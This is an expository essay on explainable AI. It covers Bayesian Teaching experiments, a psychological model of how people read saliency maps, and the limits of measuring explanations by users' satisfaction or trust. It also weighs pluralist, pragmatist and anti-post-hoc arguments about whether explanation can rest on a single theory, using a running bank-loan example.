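Suppose the bank's network relies mainly on missed payments. A loan officer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of this and a 70 per cent chance that it relies mainly on income. The bank can show the officer one of its past refusals, and the officer has a rough idea of how likely each refusal would be under either theory.

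| Refused applicant | Chance of refusal if missed payments matter most | Chance if income matters most | Officer's belief in missed payments afterwards | Probability that the teacher shows this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, two missed payments | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Good income, one missed payment | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Good income, two missed payments | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.45 |

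The belief in the last row, for example, is (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79. The final column divides each belief by the total of all three, 1.77. The officer learns nothing from the first applicant, because both theories predict the refusal equally well. An officer who already suspected missed payments would learn less from the cases. This dependence on the reader's prior beliefs is the theory's main difference from SHAP, whose scores are the same for every reader.

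The formula doesn't require the intended conclusion to be true. A bank could use the formula to choose cases that lead its officers to believe the network relies on income when it doesn't. Researchers have avoided this problem by using the model's actual output, which anyone can check, as the intended conclusion.

Yang, Vong and colleagues tested the theory on 631 people in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021). Participants saw photographs and predicted which of two labels, such as "barn" or "flagpole", an image-recognition network had given each one. The network had mislabelled two-thirds of these photographs. Some participants also saw two example photographs for each label, saliency maps (which show the parts of a picture that influenced the network), or both. The table compares people who saw no explanation with people who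 saw both maps and examples selected as helpful using the theory.

| Share of predictions that were right | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Network was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Network was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the network saw what they saw, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. Explanations made people more likely to expect a mistake, so they were more accurate when the network was wrong and less accurate when it was right. As with the house prices, the overall gain depends on the network being wrong unusually often. At the rates in the table, explanations would lower people's overall accuracy for any network that was wrong less than about 36 per cent of the time. For one that was wrong 10 per cent of the time, accuracy would fall from 80 to 75 per cent.

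This comparison is also between having an explanation and having none, so it can't show that the theory improved the explanation. The saliency maps can't show this either, because when Yang and colleagues applied the theory to pixels instead of whole photographs, it produced the same maps as an existing method called RISE. The theory gives RISE a rationale, which supports the claim that it can unify different approaches, but it doesn't produce better maps.

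The examples provide a fairer test, because some participants saw sets that the theory had selected as helpful and others saw random sets with the same number of pictures in the same layout. The selected examples roughly doubled the odds that people would correctly predict the network's label when the network was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. However, the random sets were not quite a neutral control. Yang and colleagues drew them evenly from the whole range between misleading and helpful, so some were likely to confuse people. That may be why participants who saw examples of either kind did no better on average than those who saw none. Perhaps the selected examples did better than the random ones mainly because they avoided confusing people.

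The model of the learner in this study was a slightly altered version of the network that people were trying to predict. It tracked human judgements well enough to be useful, but it wasn't based on research into how people learn. Yang, Folke and Shafto also say that once researchers have tested each component, they can combine components in new ways without testing every combination. The experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because maps did most to reveal the network's mistakes when people knew the objects well, while examples helped most when the objects were unfamiliar and the network was right. If the value of a medium depends this much on the audience, testing the medium and the learner separately may not be enough.

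### What people infer from a saliency map

A theory of explanation could also be useful by predicting how people will interpret an explanation, even if it doesn't generate better ones. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, made such a prediction for saliency maps. They suggest that people start by expecting the AI to classify an image as they would. They then compare the map with the one they would have drawn themselves to justify each possible label, and lean towards the label whose map is more similar. For an image x, a map e and a label c:

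P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here P(c | x) is what people expect before they see the map, and the sum covers all the labels under consideration. The other term measures how well the map fits the label:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[ −λ(1 − similarity) ]

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how quickly a mismatch counts against a label. The exponential form comes from Roger Shepard's law of generalisation, an established psychological finding about how people extend what they know about one thing to similar things.

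Suppose a photograph shows a toaster and something that looks like a quill. People think there is a 70 per cent chance that the AI called it a toaster. The saliency map has a similarity of 0.4 to the map they would draw for "toaster" and 0.8 to the one for "quill". If λ is 5, the map favours "quill" by a factor of exp(5 × (0.8 − 0.4)), or about 7.4. The probability of "quill" rises from 0.30 to (0.30 × 7.4) / (0.30 × 7.4 + 0.70) = 0.76.

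To test the theory, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. They measured starting beliefs by asking 41 people to guess the AI's label without a map, and asked 46 others to guess with one. Separate groups outlined the parts of each picture they thought important for each label. The results supported all six hypotheses that Yang and colleagues had registered in advance. Across the photographs, the predicted and actual accuracy of people's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect.

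That figure makes the theory look a little better than it is, because the formula includes the starting beliefs that the researchers had already measured. In a harder test, the theory predicted people's guesses better than those beliefs did alone, but only modestly, reducing the mean squared error by 0.014 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). The theory also did slightly better than a version that compared maps pixel by pixel, which is less like the way people judge similarity.

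On average, the maps raised the share of correct guesses by 8 percentage points, but they lowered it for 33 of the 89 photographs. The most useful result is that the theory accounted for both the successes and the failures, without information about whether the AI had been right. A developer could in principle use it to discard misleading maps before anyone saw them. A standard test of faithfulness wouldn't catch these maps, because a map can be faithful to the model and still lead people to the wrong conclusion. However, the method currently requires collecting people's drawings for every image and label, and the study didn't test whether removing the misleading maps helps users.

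### Feeling informed and being informed

These experiments show that asking people whether they liked an explanation, the easiest way to evaluate it, can be misleading. In the two experiments on predicting an app's decisions, people preferred counterfactual explanations to causal ones but learned no more from them. The rules made people feel that they understood the insulin adviser better, but how well they thought they understood it had practically no correlation with how well they predicted its advice. Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned, and those who enjoyed the task more had learned very slightly less.

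Trust is also an unreliable measure of success. In the same experiment, people who felt closer to the AI, a measure that included trust, made more accurate choices while it was helping them, but they also followed more of its mistakes. An explanation that increased trust would look like an improvement on most questionnaires, even if that trust was unwarranted.

Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, reviewed 65 user studies and found that researchers measure many different things, from feelings about the system to task performance, often with unvalidated questionnaires. They also found that many studies evaluate the system as a whole and neglect the explanation. A positive result may then reflect a good interface or an accurate model. These habits make it hard to pool results across studies and even harder to compare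 theories of explanation.

Even objective measures can favour different explanations. The contrast with a predicted choice helped people learn to pick exercises by themselves, but it didn't improve their choices while the AI was available. A bank would see no benefit from such explanations in its officers' daily decisions while its network is running, but it has more reason to use them if it wants officers to cope when the network fails. The experiment tested people immediately after they practised, so it doesn't show how long the learning lasts.

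## The case against any single theory of explanation for AI

In the exercise experiment, the value of a contrastive explanation depended on whether people needed to learn the task or just to choose well with the AI's help. Pluralists believe that the value of every explanation depends on what people need it for, and that XAI therefore can't rest on a single theory. Their argument runs as follows:

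- What makes an explanation good depends on the question, the audience and the purpose.
- These vary, and no common measure ranks explanations across all of them.
- A foundation would have to determine which explanations are correct regardless of question, audience and purpose.
- So XAI can't have a foundation.

Many XAI researchers accept that good explanations depend on the audience and purpose, but some of them reject the conclusion.

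### Pragmatist theories

Van Fraassen made context part of explanation in 1980. In 1983, the philosopher Peter Achinstein started from the act of explaining, in which a speaker tries to make something understandable to an audience. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes non-pragmatic theories, which define an explanation as the correct answer to a question, from pragmatic theories, which define it as a good answer for an explainer to give to a particular audience. On a pragmatic theory, a correct answer isn't good if the audience can't understand it. The paper argues that pragmatic theories suit XAI better because the demand for explanations comes largely from what users can legitimately expect.

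In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue that an event has no single correct explanation, because they think a reason explains something only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, enables the hearer to act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. Their example is the question of why a certain car is red. In a physics class, the answer might be that it reflects light with a wavelength of about 625 to 740 nanometres. Police looking for a blue car might want to hear that someone painted it. A friend who knows the owner dislikes red might want to hear that the dealer had no other colour.

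Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also expects no single strategy to work for every user, but objects that van Fraassen's and Achinstein's theories lack any objectivity. Páez wants XAI to aim instead for understanding, which people can gain from models and idealisations that aren't literally true. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false.

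### Good answers and correct answers

The red car example supports pluralism less than it seems to, because the physics teacher and the police use the same words to ask different questions. Van Fraassen's theory already distinguishes such questions by the alternatives they contrast and the kind of answer wanted. Besold and Uckelman give a better example, in which the question stays the same but the listener changes. The answer about wavelengths is correct but useless to someone with no concept of light waves.

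In medicine, an explanation's purpose often determines what people need to know. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, cite a study of a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. Clinicians wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They weren't interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, point out that emergency doctors look for immediate causes they can change, while preventive medicine looks for more distant ones, such as lifestyle and genes. They conclude that medical XAI can't assume a single model of causation. Feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a counterfactual or a mechanism.

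These examples show that an explanation's usefulness depends on its audience and purpose, but not that its correctness does. A statement about what data the sepsis tool uses is true or false regardless of who hears it. Pluralists argue from what makes explanations good to what makes them correct, so they need a reason to think that correctness varies too.

Besold and Uckelman come closest to making a case against any single theory, because they don't require explanations to be strictly true. But they reject thunderbolts thrown by Zeus as a good explanation of thunder, because that is too far from the truth. This standard doesn't depend on the listener, although they leave open how much truth an explanation needs. They also claim that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, because each person's knowledge is private. The experiments on psychological designs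 count against this, since researchers were able to measure which explanations helped people predict a model's output or make better decisions.

Páez argues that true explanations of black-box models are impossible in principle, partly because the models are complex and partly because developers use randomness to train them. This claim is too strong, because randomness in training doesn't rule out true statements about the finished network, and a solver can prove that certain features guarantee a small network's output.

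Müller, Toborek and colleagues separate correctness from usefulness in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, which applies van Fraassen's broader philosophy of science. On his view, a theory has to fit the observations, and scientists may choose between theories that fit equally well by how useful they are. The paper's algorithm builds a "theory" of a black-box model out of boxes, each a range of feature values with a predicted output. When the model's output contradicts a box, the algorithm redraws it. Two users could prefer different sets of boxes, but both sets would have to match every output observed so far. But the algorithm relies on an existing attribution method to choose the features for each box. If that method picks the wrong features, the boxes could match the outputs without reflecting how the model produces them.

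### A common measure

The claim that no common measure exists is harder to assess. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes evaluating explanations by decision theory. This offers one possible measure, which is how much an explanation improves the expected result of a decision. Suppose ten in every 100 of the bank's refusals are mistakes, and each mistake costs the bank €500 in lost profit. If an explanation helps loan officers find and reverse four of these mistakes without making new ones, it is worth €2,000 per 100 refusals. The bank could compare a SHAP table, a counterfactual and a contrastive explanation on this scale without first deciding what an explanation is.

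The same calculation would work for an applicant deciding which debt to repay. But if one explanation saved the bank €2,000 and another saved its applicants €1,500, someone would have to decide whose money matters more to rank the two. Some purposes, such as finding out whether a refusal was lawful, also have no obvious price. Decision theory therefore provides a common way to measure explanations for any purpose with a clear payoff, but not a single ranking for all purposes.

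Nyrup and Robinson defend relative standards by comparing "good explanation" to words like "tall" and "big". A height of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but whether someone is tall for a miner is still an objective matter, so a standard can be both relative and objective. XAI researchers, however, have no unit for measuring explanations as centimetres measure the heights of both miners and basketball players.

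### Audience and purpose as parameters

The best reply to the pluralists is that a single foundation can include audience and purpose as parameters. Shadows vary in length, but one formula can still describe them because it includes the angle of the sun.

Nyrup and Robinson define a model as explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences required for a given purpose. They apply this definition to a model from a Beijing hospital that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover within 12 months. The model is a linear function of nine features, including the patient's age and activity in particular brain areas, and its developers said it had good interpretability. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it does for neuroscientists, because neuroscientists can compare the features with those in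 earlier studies. They consider doctors separately, since a doctor may need to decide whether to use the model at all or how to treat one patient.

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, offer a more formal version. They define an explanation as a way of representing a model that is tied to a particular audience, language and purpose. A model is explainable if it has an explanation that

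- represents the model accurately;
- uses a language the audience understands;
- fulfils the purpose.

Merry and colleagues test whether a model is explainable by dividing it into parts and attaching a hypothesis and evidence to each. For the bank's formula, one hypothesis would be "each missed payment lowers the score by 0.14", and the evidence would be the formula itself. Further hypotheses must cover how the parts combine, in this case by addition. If the hypotheses cover every part and every combination, the model passes. Merry and colleagues report that they explained all of PREDICT, a model of cardiovascular risk that doctors in New Zealand use. They present the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable.

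A pluralist can respond that such a definition ranks no methods until someone specifies the audience, language and purpose. This is largely right, since the definition doesn't by itself favour SHAP over counterfactuals. But Merry and colleagues' requirement of a hypothesis rules out a bare list of attribution scores as an explanation for any audience. Such a list makes no claim about how the model behaves and can only serve as evidence for one.

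Filling in the definition's parameters also largely settles which explanation is better. Suppose the audience is the refused applicant, the language is euros and missed payments, and the purpose is to find out what input the network would have accepted. The advice about €6,000 of debt then does better than the SHAP table, and anyone with access to the network can check it. If the purpose is instead to find out why this applicant scored below average, the table does better. The definition doesn't determine which purpose the bank should serve, but a theory of explanation may not need to. Nyrup and Robinson regard the choice of purpose as an ethical question and want people to debate it openly instead of disguising it as a dispute about the word "explanation".

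In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) show how developers could put this into practice. The user specifies the kind of answer wanted, which is van Fraassen's relevance relation, and the developer designs an algorithm that produces it. For example, a chemist might want to know which part of a molecule led a network to classify it as it did. An existing tool, GNNExplainer, searches for a small part of the molecule that carries much of the information about the network's output. Naik and Turán admit that their approach postpones a problem, because somebody still has to find out what users want. They expect this to be easiest in science, medicine and forensics, where users already have a rough idea of what they mean by an explanation.

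A more serious difficulty is that a purpose can be bad. Critics had accused van Fraassen of allowing astrological explanations, and Nyrup and Robinson accept a limited version of this result. Suppose a model predicts that a patient won't recover from a coma, and the only purpose of explaining the prediction is to give relatives who believe in astrology a coherent story, whether or not it is true. An account based on the stars would then be a good explanation. They reply that people nearly always want accuracy as well, and that a doctor who offered only a comforting story would violate medical ethics. By the same reasoning, a bank whose only purpose was to calm its applicants could give a soothing falsehood and call it a good explanation. A regulator could still judge the falsehood by the regulator's own purpose, since in Nyrup and Robinson's framework the people discussing the explanation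 set the purpose, not the bank.

Merry and colleagues face a similar problem with evidence. They require that each claim can be checked by a method the audience accepts as adequate. If acceptance is enough, a false claim could pass with a credulous audience. If the method must also be reliable, the definition includes a standard of correctness that applies to every audience. Their requirement that an explanation represent the model accurately suggests that the method must be reliable. In that case, the parameters determine what an explanation should cover and how to express it, but its truth depends on the model.

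### The record of philosophy

Pluralists can also point out that philosophers have sought a theory of explanation since 1948 and, as Naik and Turán note, still have no generally accepted one. Philosophers have disagreed even about simple cases, such as what explains a flagpole's shadow, so XAI researchers seem unlikely to agree about neural networks.

Older disputes about explanation have reappeared in XAI, which is some evidence against a shared definition. Mechanists disagreed about how much molecular detail an explanation needs, and interpretability researchers later had the same disagreement about circuits. Experiments on networks haven't settled it.

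Philosophers and AI researchers need different things from a theory of explanation. Naik and Turán observe that philosophers try to capture scientific explanation precisely, so one convincing counterexample can refute a theory. In AI, a theory that works for many cases is useful even if it misses others, but a computer has to be able to produce the explanations in a reasonable time. Unlike most scientists, XAI researchers can also run a model on any input, change any weight and repeat the experiment exactly.

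The philosophers' disagreement is even weaker evidence against a shared test. They mostly judged theories by whether people would accept the results as explanations, whereas whether one fewer missed payment would have led to approval is a fact about the network. Philosophers have also made progress without fully agreeing. Hardly anyone now thinks that deriving an event from laws is enough to explain it.

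### Conflicting assumptions in similar methods

In their 2025 analysis of the assumptions behind XAI methods, Mattioli and colleagues argue that the disagreement lies inside the methods themselves. They read the papers that introduced well-known methods and asked whether each one assumed that explanations exist independently of people, and how far people can know them. They sorted the methods into four "paradigms", a term they take from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Four methods that all use gradients to highlight an image ended up in four different paradigms:

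| Method | Assumption about explanations | Paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | They exist, and calculation reveals them completely | Logical positivist |
| Grad-CAM | They exist, but people can study them only from a particular standpoint | Contemporary realist |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores back through the network | They are constructions of the human mind | Interpretive |
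| Integrated Gradients | They exist only relative to a reference input | Postmodern |

Mattioli and colleagues conclude that small technical changes to a method can greatly change what it assumes, and that comparing methods from different paradigms may be difficult or even meaningless. A hospital that believes there is a fact about why a model classified a scan as cancerous should therefore be wary of a method whose makers assumed there is no such fact.

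The warning is useful, but the claim that such methods can't be compared goes too far. For the bank's linear formula, the gradient for missed payments is −0.14. Multiplying it by the applicant's distance from the average, 1.5 missed payments, gives −0.21, which is the SHAP score and also the Integrated Gradients score if the average applicant is the reference. One multiplication thus turns the result of the "positivist" method, the gradient, into that of the "postmodern" one, Integrated Gradients, and this matches the result of SHAP, which Mattioli and colleagues class as realist. The gradient and Integrated Gradients measure different properties of the same function, and a shared formalism can express both.

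The classification also depends on how researchers happened to justify their methods. Mattioli and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries aren't always clear, and that later work may justify a method differently. They suggest testing methods from every paradigm in user studies, which only makes sense if the methods can be compared. Their analysis is good evidence that XAI researchers don't currently share a definition of explanation, but it isn't good evidence that they couldn't share one.

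### Giving up post-hoc explanation

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, whose 49 authors include Haufe and Karimi, reaches a more radical conclusion than the pluralists do. It argues that post-hoc explanation of complex models for end users is paradoxical and that reforming it may make matters worse. It doesn't object to models that are readable by design, or to developers using XAI tools for debugging.

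One of their two paradoxes is the familiar conflict between faithful explanations that are too complex to understand and simple ones that aren't faithful. The other concerns proxy models. Suppose a second model, M₂, is meant to explain a black-box model, M₁. The paper defines a set of deficient proxies:

P = { M₂ : M₂ does not completely and faithfully match M₁ }

A complete proxy represents all of M₁'s computational mechanisms in sufficient detail, and a faithful one has roughly the same internal process. There are then two cases:

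- **M₂ is not in P.** The proxy fully explains M₁, so M₁ is no longer a black box and the proxy is superfluous.
- **M₂ is in P.** The relationship between the two models remains opaque, so a third model, M₃, has to explain it. If M₃ is complete and faithful, it makes all the models interpretable and the proxies superfluous. If it isn't, it needs an M₄, and so on without end.

If the proxy succeeds, it therefore becomes unnecessary, and if it fails, an infinite regress follows. The paper compares this to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. But Russell's set leads to a contradiction, since it would have to both contain itself and not contain itself, and neither case here is contradictory. If the bank discovered that its network amounted to a three-term formula, the network would stop being a black box because the formula had explained it, so the formula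 would not be superfluous.

The regress depends on treating every incomplete explanation as unfaithful. A subway map, one of Páez's examples, distorts the distances between stations but has to show the correct lines, stations and intersections. Passengers don't need a second map to explain the first, as long as they know it isn't to scale. Similarly, the statement that one fewer missed payment would have led to approval omits almost everything about the network but is accurate about what it covers. The bank can check it by running the network once, without building a third model. The paper's own definition of completeness requires only "sufficient detail", and how much is sufficient depends on the purpose.

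This reply works only when people know where the explanation stops being reliable. Páez requires this for using simplified models and, citing Mittelstadt and colleagues, warns that a local approximation can mislead someone who doesn't understand its limits. Many XAI methods don't meet this requirement. For example, the Anchors rule about reptiles included nothing to indicate that it would be wrong about a toad.

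The paper also relies on evidence from actual systems. It cites a study by Hoffman of 34 XAI systems from 2019 to 2021, chosen from 165 articles because they produced real machine-generated explanations. Hoffman sorted the explanations into seven categories:

1. basic surface features;
2. examples of success;
3. examples of failure;
4. the AI's reasoning;
5. diagnosis of failures;
6. exploration by the user;
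7. interactive adaptation.

According to the paper, most systems offered the lower levels of support or weren't interactive, and interactive adaptation, the most helpful category, was used least. This supports the complaint that developers have produced shallow explanations, but it doesn't show that they had to. It seems a better argument for building interactive explanations than for abandoning explanation. The paper also cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations failed to protect clinicians from the bias, but because the figure combines the effects of the bad advice and the explanations, it doesn't show that the explanations added to the harm.

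The paper proposes four lines of work in place of post-hoc explanation. Experts would test and certify AI outputs in each field, philosophers and scientists would work out when AI results count as knowledge, designers would adapt systems to particular groups of users, and developers would continue analysing models without claiming to explain the world. The paper compares certification to the approval of paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. It rejects the alternative of having experts check explanations, arguing that this would only produce "expert-endorsed misinformation". That objection is fair when explanations are unfaithful, but not when they are accurate but incomplete.

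Some of the proposed replacements also lack solid evidence. The paper lists evaluative AI among "proven approaches that demonstrate superior effectiveness", but the two experiments on evaluative AI described earlier gave conflicting results.

Verification is still a sensible priority where experts can find out whether an output was right. A hospital can compare a diagnosis with later tests. This is harder for the bank, which never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Even if a network were certified as accurate, a refused applicant would not know what to change, and an auditor would not know whether the refusal depended on something the law forbids.
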